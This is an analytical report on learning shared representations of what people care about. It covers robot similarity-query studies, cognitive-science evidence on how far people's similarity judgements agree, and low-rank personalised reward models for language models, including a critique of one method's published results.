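SIRL and the two preference methods each received the same number of training answers, from 100 to 1,000. MultiPref had to divide its answers among the people it learned from. With 50 people, a total of 100 gives two answers per person, and 1,000 gives only 20.

When fitting heads for the accuracy test, Bobu and colleagues froze SIRL's representation but let the other methods' representations change, because each method did best that way. The random network was therefore in effect an ordinary network trained entirely on the new person's preferences, which makes it a stronger baseline than its name suggests. But for the arm, its first layer alone has about two million weights (2,037 inputs times 1,024 units), and it was trained on at most 190 answers.

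With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL had the lowest feature prediction error and the highest preference accuracy in both environments. In the gridworld, 100 answers gave about the same accuracy as 1,000. On the arm, SIRL did no better than guessing with 100 answers, because its poorly trained representation was frozen and the head could not compensate for it. With 500 and 1,000 answers, it outperformed the other methods. Starting SIRL from the autoencoder helped in the gridworld, but with 1,000 answers it made the results on the arm worse. The autoencoder alone also did badly on the arm, probably because it has to reconstruct many correlated joint positions that carry little information about what people care about.

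### Why no training often beat training on preferences

The random network often predicted new preferences better than networks pre-trained on preference answers. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a network can learn spurious correlations from preference training, and that starting from a wrongly biased representation is worse than starting from scratch.

The idealised person in SinglePref shows how this can happen even when the answers contain no errors. This person's reward is the sum of the features, so a path 0.4 metres above the table and 0.2 metres from the laptop scores the same as one with those numbers swapped, if the two paths are otherwise equal. A network can fit that reward without distinguishing the two paths, but the difference matters to a new owner who cares only about the laptop. A network with random weights mixes the inputs in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's reward,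 so it usually keeps some information about both height and laptop distance.

Training on several people with different weights did not consistently solve this, even though no single sum can then explain everyone's answers. In the gridworld, MultiPref with 10 people had a lower feature prediction error than SinglePref. With 50 people, its error was higher than the random network's, because there were too few answers per person to learn each reward. Adding more people did not reliably help on the arm either. These results are evidence that preferences are an inefficient way to teach a representation with a fixed budget of at most 1,000 answers. They don't show what would happen if thousands of people each gave many answers.

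### Nine people teach and the tenth tests

For the study with real people, Bobu and colleagues simplified the arm environment to two features, height above the table and distance to the laptop, and removed the simulated person from the scene. They recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from their campus, most with a technical background. An interface let participants replay the trajectories and rotate the view, and drew each path to make comparison easier.

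The experimenters first described the two features, with examples of what someone might want, and each participant answered 100 similarity questions. They then assigned each participant a scenario that called for a particular preference. In one, smoke filled the kitchen and the robot's mug was empty, so the arm should stay far from the table and close to the laptop. Each participant answered 100 preference questions with their scenario in mind.

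The researchers compared the representation with the random network, which had been the best realistic alternative in the simulations. For each person, they fitted a head to 70 of the preference answers and tested it on the other 30, repeating this over 50 splits. In the held-out version, they trained the representation on nine people's similarity answers, then fitted and tested a head for the person left out. They did this for each of the ten people. They also tested the representation on simulated preferences, to see how it performed without the noise in people's preference answers.

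| Test | Similarity answers used | SIRL against the random network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature prediction error | 1,000 from all ten people | About half the error, p < 0.0001 |
| Accuracy on people who helped train the representation | 1,000 from all ten people | Higher, F(1, 18) = 6.02, p = 0.025 |
| Accuracy on a held-out person | 900 from the other nine | Higher, F(1, 18) = 4.75, p = 0.043 |
| Accuracy on ten simulated rewards | 1,000 from all ten people | Higher, F(1, 18) = 16.11, p < 0.001 |

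An F statistic compares the difference between the two methods with the spread of scores within each method. These values imply that the choice of method accounts for about 25% of the variation in accuracy for people who helped train the representation, 21% for held-out people and 47% for simulated rewards. Bobu and colleagues describe the effect in the user study as much smaller than in simulation.

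The p value for held-out people is not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. A Holm correction for running several tests would put both p values for real preferences at about 0.049. The analysis also treats the 20 scores as independent, although the same ten people produced the scores for both methods. Comparing each person's two scores directly would usually be more sensitive, so the reported test may understate the evidence. However, overlap between the groups of teachers makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Any two of the ten held-out representations share eight of their nine teachers, so the ten scores do not come from ten separate trials of teaching with one group and testing on another. The 50 splits of each person's answers make the scores steadier but add no new people.

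### What was new about the person left out

Accuracy was almost the same for held-out people as for people whose answers helped train the representation. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem, because leaving one person out removed only 100 of the 1,000 similarity answers. If all ten people judge similarity by the same two features, training on the remaining 900 answers would produce nearly the same representation.

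The experimenters made the features the same for everyone by telling each participant which two mattered, and then assigned the preferences. The held-out person differed from the others in how they understood the instructions, how carefully they looked at the paths and how they traded one feature against the other. The study shows that, after such instructions, novices' similarity answers agree well enough for a robot to pool them and use the result for someone whose answers it has not seen. This agreement was not guaranteed, because some participants found the questions hard.

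The study does not show what happens when the new person judges by something the other nine ignore. Suppose nine owners don't mind how close hot coffee comes to a face. They will mark paths that differ only in that distance as similar, and the triplet loss will move the representations of those paths together. No head trained on these representations could then learn the preference of a tenth owner who does mind. A randomly initialized network whose weights can change still receives the raw joint positions, so it could learn what she wants from enough preference answers. SIRL could therefore do worse for her than this network, which it beat in the study. The risk grows as training removes more of what the other nine consider irrelevant.

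The comparison with the random network also doesn't explain why SIRL did better. The experimenters knew the two features, so they could have fitted each head directly to height and laptop distance to measure how much accuracy a correct representation can give with 70 answers. They could also have trained SIRL on the same trajectories with the answers shuffled. If that version had done nearly as well, the advantage would have come from having a small frozen representation rather than from people's answers. The user study didn't include MultiPref, the method closest to SIRL in purpose, so the two were compared only on simulated people.

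The environment stayed the same. The trajectories varied in start, goal and how they bent, but Bobu and colleagues describe no change to the laptop's position between training and testing. If the laptop stood still, neither measure could distinguish distance to the laptop from distance to its usual place, so the halved feature prediction error gives no evidence of transfer to another kitchen.

### When several features change at once

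Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the representations are better than the alternatives but still imperfect. They also acknowledge that they almost engineered participants' internal representation by explaining the context to them. A proper field study would involve people who already know a robot and have everyday tasks in mind. They warn that the results apply to young, mostly technical users. Some participants found the flat picture of a three-dimensional scene misleading, because two paths could look alike from one angle and different from another.

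The most basic difficulty is that some participants struggled to weigh the two features against each other. Take three paths with these invented values, in metres:

| Path | Height | Laptop distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For someone who weighs both features equally, A and C are the closest pair, since they differ by 0.3 while A and B differ by 0.4. For someone who counts height double, A and C differ by 0.6, so A and B are the closest pair. Both people use the same features and answer honestly, but they give the robot conflicting answers. The simulated people never disagreed in this way, because one fixed formula produced all their answers.

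Similarity answers may therefore depend partly on a person's preferences. A mild difference in weights does little harm, since both features still affect the answers. But someone who has just been thinking about breakage might ignore the laptop altogether, and those answers would teach the network to ignore it too. In the study, SIRL did slightly better for the six participants whose scenarios involved both features, and Bobu and colleagues suspect that the representation had entangled the two.

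They propose basing each question on the current estimate of which features matter, so that later questions can focus on one feature at a time. They also suggest using the time a person takes to answer to judge how much to trust the answer. Asking fewer, better questions would help in practice because the method can need hundreds of answers, although a robot maker could spread them over many users.

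### Asking people about representations in 2025 and 2026

Similarity questions have not become the standard way to teach a robot what matters. Bobu led the SIRL study, but the recent work listed on Bobu's home page is mostly about language, demonstrations and physical corrections. It includes no larger repeat of the SIRL study.

*Asking Smarter Questions* addresses the problem of several features changing at once, but in preference questions. Merker and colleagues start from known features and identify which ones the person's demonstrations left unclear. The robot then chooses pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in those features, and its model of the answers includes an assumption about which features the person will attend to. The same principle could make similarity questions easier, but the robot first needs a rough list of features, which SIRL was meant to provide.

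*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) also focuses its questions, here on how context changes a single feature. Distance to a laptop, for example, might matter more when a mug is full. The user identifies the affected feature, and all the training questions are about it. The experiments compare this method with learning a representation from general preference questions, using 100 training questions when context affects one feature and 300 when it affects several. The test uses ten held-out reward functions. Like SIRL's 20 test rewards, these represent new wishes, so they do not test whether a new person would recognise the features.

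Telling the robot in words what matters is even more direct. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a person types a correction, such as asking the robot not to spill coffee on the laptop. A language model then decides whether to add a feature, broaden an existing one or remove one that doesn't matter. Twelve participants each worked through three sequences of five corrections. The objects on the table changed between stages, so the test was harder than SIRL's in one respect. Compared with a method that can only add features, participants rated this one higher on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047).

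The experimenters again chose the preferences for the participants, fixing one for each task and showing a goal trajectory next to the robot's current one. The study also did not test whether features learned from one participant transfer to another. The method relies on a language model's common sense to interpret each correction. According to the paper, this works for widely held preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Neither this study nor SIRL's held-out test covered a person with an unusual feature.

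Other work takes a representation as given and improves the questions built on it. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask users to rank several robot behaviours at a time. They choose behaviours that are far apart in the representation, assuming people can easily tell these apart, while steering the whole set towards what the user has ranked highly so far. People used the method to teach a real robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures, and they preferred it to the alternatives. SIRL's training is meant to produce representations in which this assumption about distance holds. If two behaviours are far apart only because of something people don't notice, users will find them hard to rank.

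Triplets have had mixed success outside SIRL. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses them to define when a robot's representation of video matches a person's, but trains the representation on preferences. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) tried a triplet method and two others for learning rewards that carry over to new robot bodies, and in its conclusion describes only the other two as generalising.

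A 2025 study tested transfer to new people with more participants and less guidance, and without similarity questions. Researchers let 25 people design signals for Kuri, a small home robot, and learned features from which behaviours they chose to explore and which they passed over. The activity was open-ended, so the features came from what these people found interesting rather than from a list the experimenters had explained. When 42 other people then taught the robot their preferences, these features did better than self-supervised ones on completeness, simplicity, minimality and explainability. The self-supervised features were learned without human input, so the comparison shows that other people's choices help a new user, but not how much more that user's own choices would have added.

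## How far people's own representations agree

The experimenters in the *SIRL* user study told every participant which two features mattered. Cognitive scientists usually ask people which things are alike without saying what to look for, so their results show how far people agree without instruction. A machine can learn one representation for everybody only to the extent that people's own representations overlap.

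### Features, weights and noise

Psychologists have a model of individual differences, INDSCAL, that closely resembles a shared representation with personal heads. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* lists it among the variants of multidimensional scaling, a family of methods that turn judgements of likeness into a map on which similar items lie close together. In INDSCAL, the squared distance between items i and j for person p is

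dₚ(i, j)² = Σₖ wₚₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

Here xᵢₖ is the value of feature k for item i, which is the same for everyone, and wₚₖ is how much person p attends to that feature. The model separates three reasons why two people might give different answers.

People may weight the same features differently; one owner might count height double, for example. A head can easily adjust for this. If the representation stores height at half its usual scale, the head doubles the weight on height and the reward stays the same.

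Two people may use different features, so that a weight is zero for one and not for the other. A head can give zero weight to a feature that its owner doesn't care about, but it cannot add one that is missing from the representation, as in the case of the owner who minds hot coffee near her face.

Finally, a person may answer the same question differently if asked again. No head can predict this noise, but more answers from the same person reduce its effect on the fitted weights.

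### An average that describes nobody

Pooling answers can hide which of these reasons applies. Suppose one owner judges movements only by height and another only by distance from the laptop. Path A runs low and near the laptop, B low and far from it, and C high and near it. If each feature is 0 or 1, the squared distances are as follows.

| Pair | Owner who judges by height | Owner who judges by laptop distance | Average |
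|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averages describe a person who attends to both features equally, which neither owner does. Such a person couldn't say whether A is more like B or more like C, but both owners answer without hesitation and always give opposite answers. Their pooled answers split 50–50, as if both had guessed. Asking each owner the same question again would reveal the difference, because the owners would repeat their answers and guessers would do so only half the time.

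In *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, Ashby, Maddox and Lee (1994) warn that averaged similarity ratings will probably fit a standard scaling model well whatever the structure of each person's ratings, and often do so even when the model fits none of the individuals. They suspect this happens because averaging makes data more symmetric. For example, one person might rate two movements 2 apart in one order and 4 apart in the other, while a second person does the reverse. The average is 3 in both orders. A map can reproduce that average but neither person's ratings, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

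A good fit to pooled data is therefore no evidence about any individual. A shared representation, however, is meant to contain every feature that somebody needs. In INDSCAL, averaging squared distances gives each feature its average weight, so a feature disappears only if nobody uses it. In the example, the averaged map contains both height and laptop distance, and a head can recover either. But rare features shrink on the map. If one person in a hundred uses a feature, its average weight is a hundredth of what it would be if everyone used it, and its scale is a tenth. A head can multiply the feature by ten, but that also multiplies any error in it by ten.

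Colón and Rogers (2025), in *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, collected enough answers from each person to map that person's representation separately. They had 41 people judge faces, 39 judge places and 47 judge objects. Each set contained 32 generated images that varied in five two-valued attributes. Each participant answered 600 questions, choosing which of two images was more like a third by any criterion they liked.

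Colón and Rogers then grouped people with similar maps, which gave three groups for faces and two each for places and objects. They computed a map for each group and predicted the attributes from it using logistic regression, the equivalent of a linear probe for yes-or-no features. The table shows the accuracy for faces, where guessing gives 50%.

| Attribute | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
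| Race | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Gender | 100% | 50% | 94% |
| Age | 99% | 53% | 70% |
| Urban or rural setting | 54% | 91% | 35% |
| Time of day | 59% | 82% | 49% |

Groups 1 and 2 use mostly different features. A representation trained only on group 1 would give the prediction head for someone in group 2 almost no information about the setting, and one trained only on group 2 would lack information about age and gender. Groups 1 and 3 differ mainly in how clearly they reflect age, which looks more like a difference in how they weight the same features.

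In a related study, Colón, Peplinski and Rogers computed a single map for all 118 participants. It reliably encoded all five attributes, which none of the three face groups' maps does. The single map would be a misleading description of how people see faces, but it would be a better basis for a shared representation than any one group's map.

The evidence for individual differences is stronger than the evidence for these particular groups. In all three domains, a person's own map predicted their held-out answers better than other people's maps did. Maps from the same group predicted those answers better than maps from other groups for faces and objects, but not for places (p = 0.21). Colón and Rogers chose the number of groups using a score that requires at least two, so they could not have found that a single group fit best.

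### How many versions of a finch

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many versions of a common concept exist. The study recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each person one target from a list of ten animals or ten American politicians. Someone assigned "finch" might be asked whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to it. There were 36 such questions, one for each pair of the other nine items, and each appeared twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time.

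The researchers then clustered people by their 36 answers, using a model that doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. The model's prior, called a Chinese restaurant process, favors few clusters. It adds people one at a time, and each person either joins an existing cluster, with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one. At the setting used, the eleventh person has a 1 in 11 chance of starting a new cluster. The model can still split a cluster if doing so explains the answers much better.

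The model also needs to know how much people in one cluster may disagree. Marti and colleagues set its noise parameter α to 0.16, which makes two answers from the same cluster agree with probability

(1 + α) / (1 + 2α) = 1.16 / 1.32 ≈ 0.88

This matches how often people gave the same answer when asked twice. Roughly, two people hold the same concept if their answers differ no more than one person's two answers do.

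With about 100 people per concept, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Starting from the assumption that all clusterings are equally likely gave similar ranges. To estimate how many versions of a concept the sample had missed, the researchers used a formula that ecologists use to count unseen species. If f₁ clusters contain one person and f₂ contain two, its basic form adds about f₁² / (2f₂). For example, it adds four when there are four clusters of one and two clusters of two. A refined formula gave estimates of up to about 50 versions in the population. The researchers' summary is that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions.

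How much people agree depends on how many of them share each version, as well as on the number of versions. The chance that two random people held the same version (fell in the same cluster) was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. Marti and colleagues think these figures are too high, because more questions would reveal more differences.

They also report an average reliability between people of 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%, and take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. Values below 50% don't fit that interpretation. If a share q of people gives one answer to a two-way question, two random people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below one half. The clustering is safer evidence because it doesn't use this figure.

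A second experiment asked about features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives, and 1,000 others said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or politicians. Clustering these answers gave 6 to 11 versions of each animal and 6 to 16 of each politician. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Part of this disagreement may be about what "graceful" means.

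Finding ten clusters of people doesn't show that a machine needs ten representations. As Marti and colleagues acknowledge, their method doesn't identify what the people in different clusters disagree about. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale may know the same facts about all three animals, but one may give more weight to being a bird and the other to swimming. A head on a shared representation could account for that difference. Clustering can also divide a smooth range of weights into separate groups, because a small change in weight reverses the answers to close questions. Each question and its repeat came in the same session, so someone whose judgements vary from day to day would still look consistent.

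People were mostly unaware of these differences. At most levels of actual agreement, they guessed that about two thirds of others would answer as they had. A new owner is therefore unlikely to warn a robot that her judgements are unusual, but she may still be able to tell it what she attends to. *The influence of expertise and individual differences on psychological embeddings* compared Japanese speakers with people who don't speak the language and found that the strategies they reported were closely related to the structure of their similarity judgements. The non-speakers relied on perceptual strategies, while the speakers also used conceptual ones, which reweighting purely perceptual features would not capture.

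### Matching colours without their names

The difference between groups of people is well understood in colour vision. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, most of whom probably had some red–green deficiency. Each person rated only a small part of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers built each map from 75 ratings by each of 128 people, then compared the maps of different groups.

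Most comparisons assume that one group's red corresponds to the other group's red. Kawakita and colleagues removed the names and tried to match the colours using only the distances between colours within each group. Suppose one group has red and orange 1 apart, orange and blue 4 apart, and red and blue 5 apart. The other group has three unnamed colours, with Y and Z 1 apart, Z and X 4 apart, and Y and X 5 apart. The only matching that preserves every distance makes Y red, Z orange and X blue.

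For 93 colours, they used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the matching Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

over all i, j, k and l. D and D′ hold the distances within the two groups, and Γᵢₖ is the share of colour i in one group that goes to colour k in the other. The cost is low when pairs of colours go to pairs that are about equally far apart. The search can get stuck on poor matchings, so the researchers ran it 200 times and kept the one with the lowest cost. Only then did they restore the names and count the correct matches.

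They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups in each comparison. The table gives the average share of colours whose correct partner was the strongest match, or among the five strongest. Each correlation between the two groups' distances comes from a single example pair of groups.

| Groups compared | Correlation of distances | Strongest match correct | Correct match in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
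| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Reddish and greenish colours lie close together on the map of people with atypical colour vision and far apart on the map of people with typical colour vision. Representational similarity analysis would still give a correlation of 0.66 between the two maps. In simulations, Kawakita and colleagues produced pairs of maps that all correlated at about 0.7, but their matching rates ranged from nearly perfect to chance.

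Noise is unlikely to explain why the two groups failed to match each other, because the matches within each group were good. The procedure may have contributed a little, because the groups used different response scales and saw the colours in slightly different positions.

The good matches also don't show that individuals with typical vision agree with each other. Two large random groups from the same population contain about the same mix of people, so their averages will be similar even if the people in each group differ widely. Kawakita and colleagues limit their conclusions to groups and estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

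Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, made a separate map for each person, describing each of 58 colours with three numbers. A person's own map predicted their held-out judgements better than other people's maps did (p < 0.0001), and better than a standard colour space (p < 0.0005). People fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and one with a more continuous range. Reweighting a continuous scale doesn't create sharp boundaries between categories, so a weighted sum may not capture this difference, but a small neural network used as a head could.

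A machine can also match one group of people but not another. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that GPT-4's colour similarities correlated at 0.67 with those of people with atypical vision, but the matching rate without labels was only 1.08%. Kawakita and colleagues report that recent language models do align without labels with people who have typical vision.

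A household robot has an easier task than matching without names, because it knows which scene each answer is about. One representation could therefore still serve both groups, depending on whose answers trained it. If the training answers came from people who distinguish red from green, a head for a colour-blind owner can ignore the distinction. If they all came from people who see red and green as nearly the same, the representation will tend to merge red mugs with green ones.

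## One set of reward features for many users of a language model

Researchers can collect preferences about chatbots from far more people than they can about robots, because people need only a screen to choose between two written responses. Since 2025, several groups have used such choices to learn one set of reward features for all users, then fitted a few weights for each new user. The first results on held-out people looked very good, but in later tests with real users, nearly all of the measurable benefit came from what users have in common.

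### From an embedding to a user's weights

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, low-rank reward modelling. The idea comes from recommender systems. A film recommender can use a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, where each cell holds how much that user likes that film. Most cells are empty because each user has seen only some of the films. If tastes differ in only a few ways, the table is low-rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few basis rows. A few known cells in a user's row are then enough to estimate that user's weights and fill in the rest.

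For a language model, each column would be a prompt together with a response, and there are far too many possible texts to list. LoRe therefore replaces the basis rows with functions that can score any text. A frozen reward model, one that gives everybody the same reward, first turns a prompt x and a response y into an embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers. A matrix A then reduces the embedding to a few reward directions, and each user u has a weight for each direction:

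r_u(x, y) = w_u · A e(x, y)

In this report's terms, A e(x, y) is the representation φ and w_u is the head. LoRe requires the weights to be at least 0 and add up to 1.

Training fits A and the weights of all the training users together, to maximize the probability of their recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Each user counts equally, however many choices they made. For a new user, A stays frozen and only that user's weights are fitted. With ten directions, A contains 40,960 numbers and each new user adds ten.

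### LoRe on seen and unseen users

Bose and colleagues distinguish "seen" users, whose choices trained the basis, from "unseen" users, who were held out. They tested both groups on new comparisons from three datasets.

The users in PersonalLLM are simulated. Each scores responses with a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, and in the most diverse setting nearly every user follows only one of the ten. The 1,000 seen users each gave 45 comparisons, and the 1,000 unseen users each gave nine. TL;DR contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Bose and colleagues used 20 seen workers, with up to 150 training comparisons each, and 20 unseen workers, with 50 each.

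PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, is the most varied of the three. It records 8,011 live conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Bose and colleagues dropped people with few conversations, which left 643 seen and 643 unseen users. They had fewer than four comparisons per person for fitting the weights.

The table shows the percentage of test choices that each method predicted correctly. The PersonalLLM results are for the most diverse users, and the TL;DR results use 150 training comparisons per seen user. The shared reward is a single linear reward fitted to everybody's choices. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a neural network to turn a user's choices into a code that the reward model takes as input. PAL represents each user as an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it.

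| Method | PersonalLLM, seen | PersonalLLM, unseen | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 86.3 | 86.4 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| VPL | 86.4 | 86.5 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 85.0 | 86.5 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 94.3 | 93.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

On PRISM, PAL beats the shared reward by almost seven points on seen users but falls two points behind it on unseen users, which shows that its representation is fitted to the people it was trained on. LoRe keeps its whole advantage over the shared reward on unseen users.

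The PersonalLLM result is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The 1,000 seen users are spread over ten reward models, so an unseen user who follows one of those models has about a hundred very similar users in the training data. Like the held-out person in the *SIRL* study, this user gives new answers that depend on features already covered in training.

The PRISM result is harder to explain. If every user had the same weights, LoRe would be a single linear reward on the same embeddings, like the shared reward in the table. So unless one was trained better than the other, LoRe's ten-point gain on unseen users must come from fitting each person's weights to fewer than four choices.

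### Other ways to learn the basis and the weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same weighted sum but allow negative weights. They train a small language model to compute the directions instead of keeping the embedding frozen. Learning directions and weights together is unstable because each depends on the other, and training can settle on a poor combination. They therefore start from a singular value decomposition of the table of users' choices, a standard way to find the few patterns that best reproduce a table. They also penalize large weights to keep the later training stable.

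This starting point works only if many users judge the same pairs of responses. PRISM's participants did not, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the users and add 50 judgements per prompt. Their other dataset, Attributes, is entirely synthetic. It has 84 users, each with two traits, such as preferring short or formal answers.

The method chooses each question for a new user based on what the earlier answers have left most uncertain. Suppose the reward features are length and formality, and a user has answered four questions about pairs of responses that differed by 1 in length and not at all in formality. If the current estimate gave both responses in each pair an even chance of being chosen, each answer adds 0.25 to a measure of how well the answers determine the length weight. That measure rises from 1 to 2, while the one for formality stays at 1. The uncertainty about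 a new pair that differs by 1 in just one feature is one over the square root of that feature's measure, or 0.71 for length and 1 for formality, so the next question is about formality. On PRISM, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on users and prompts that were both absent from training, which is stricter than holding out only the users or only the prompts. With fewer than ten answers from each simulated user, the method's ROC AUC, a measure of how well predictions separate the two possible choices, was 10–15% higher than that of a single shared reward.

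They also recruited 28 volunteers to test the directions learned from the synthetic Attributes users. Each volunteer made 15 choices to set their own weights, then 15 more between a default GPT-4o response and a personalised version of it. The personalised version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is evidence that directions learned from simulated people can help real ones, but it doesn't show that the individual weights mattered. If most volunteers wanted, say, shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, one adjustment for everybody could have won just as often. Giving each volunteer some responses personalised for another volunteer would have tested this.

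Barreto and colleagues add a theory of how many people are needed. Suppose m raters each make n choices. For a model fixed in advance, the gap between its training loss and its generalisation loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

[g + √(g² + 18 · g · m · (V_within / n + V_between))] / (3m), with g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is the variance of the loss across one rater's choices, averaged over raters, and V_between is the variance of the average loss between raters. More choices per rater shrink only the first term. As a made-up example, take a loss that runs from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.05 within raters and 0.02 between them. With 50 choices from each of 20 raters, the limit is 0.169 at 95% probability. Unlimited choices from the same 20 raters lower it only to 0.167, while one choice from each of 1,000 raters lowers it to 0.024.

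The bound limits how misleading the training loss can be, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss is low. A single choice gives very little information about a rater's weights, so a method that has to learn them needs more than one choice from each person.

Barreto and colleagues tested their reward features on 500 held-out simulated users. They defined 13 properties of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each user liked or disliked each one, which gives 8,192 possible users. The model had to learn its own features from the users' choices. With ten choices from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's other choices correctly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than guessing.

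Their most informative comparison was with a reward model trained without distinguishing between raters. Refitting its final layer to each new user worked no better than using the model unchanged. The features that predict an average rater's choices apparently did not include what individual raters disagreed about. The idealised person in *SIRL* taught a robot too little for a similar reason.

In a second experiment, eight or ten existing reward models stood in for users, and each was held out in turn. The reward features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Barreto and colleagues kept only comparisons on which more than two of these models disagreed with the majority, so the result provides little evidence about everyday requests on which most people agree. Each reward model also reflects the average of many people's preferences.

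*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduces VRF, which also estimates how uncertain a user's weights are. Each of the user's choices gives a bell curve over possible preferences, and VRF multiplies these curves. If one choice gives a curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and another gives a curve with mean 3 and variance 2, the combined curve has mean 1 and variance 0.67. Its mean is closer to that of the narrower curve, and it is narrower than either. VRF also represents each reward direction as a bell curve, and gives a direction more weight the closer its curve is to the user's combined curve.

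VRF also moves its predictions closer to 50% when the directions disagree. Suppose a user's weights are split evenly between a direction that favours response A by 3 and one that favours response B by 1. The average favours A by 1, which gives a 73% chance of choosing A in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. VRF lowers this to 65%. VRF fits a new user in 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed the user's choices, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that optimise the weights.

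### Other researchers' tests of LoRe

The VRF experiments include LoRe and a plain shared reward, both built on a smaller language model than the one Bose and colleagues used. The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen users, again with the most diverse PersonalLLM users and 150 comparisons per seen TL;DR user.

| Dataset | Shared reward | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
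| TL;DR | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

LoRe no longer has its ten-point advantage on PRISM. VRF leads the shared reward by 4.6 points on simulated users but by only 2.0 and 1.4 points on real ones, where results also vary by about a point from run to run. VRF's accuracy fell little on new PRISM users, but it was already low on seen users, at 62.1%. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues reached 94.4% on seen PersonalLLM users but 81.1% on unseen ones, well below the shared reward's accuracy.

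Each of these methods outperforms the alternatives in experiments run by the people who proposed it, so independent results deserve extra weight. According to Kang, Rezk and colleagues (2025) found that methods without personalisation often match or beat personalised ones, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the responses that the reward models led to.

Eldagla and colleagues give a more specific reason to doubt LoRe's published figures. They found that LoRe's released preprocessing code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses reached the language model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around them. A reward model could identify the preferred response from this punctuation alone.

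Testing on held-out people cannot expose this spurious correlation, because the same punctuation appears in everyone's data. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the base reward model. They attribute the difference between the published results and their own to this error, citing private correspondence with LoRe's authors.

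It is unclear how much of the published advantage is due to the error. The April 2025 version of LoRe, which does not mention the error, reports 71.0% on PRISM, far below 98%. In that version, the shared reward used the same embeddings and scored only 61.0% on unseen users, although the punctuation should have helped it too.

### Splitting the shared part from the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues then asked how much the personal weights contribute. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, writes each user's weights as a sum:

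w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for all users, and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. Setting every δ_u to 0 leaves one reward for the whole population, called the shared direction. Personalisation adds the difference in accuracy between the full model and the shared direction.

Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights, so a single direction can represent two users with opposite tastes. LoRe requires nonnegative weights, so with a single direction it ranks responses identically for everyone, and it needs two opposite directions to represent those users. On simulated users with conflicting tastes, LoRe scored 50.9% with one direction and 88.8% with two, while Reward Basis Decomposition scored 89.0% with one.

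The main test used Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected from 15,000 participants in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 of them who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English. The median was 225, many times the number per person in PRISM. They fitted both methods to the same frozen embeddings, with the formatting corrected, and held out whole conversation turns so that comparisons from one turn could not appear in both training and test data.

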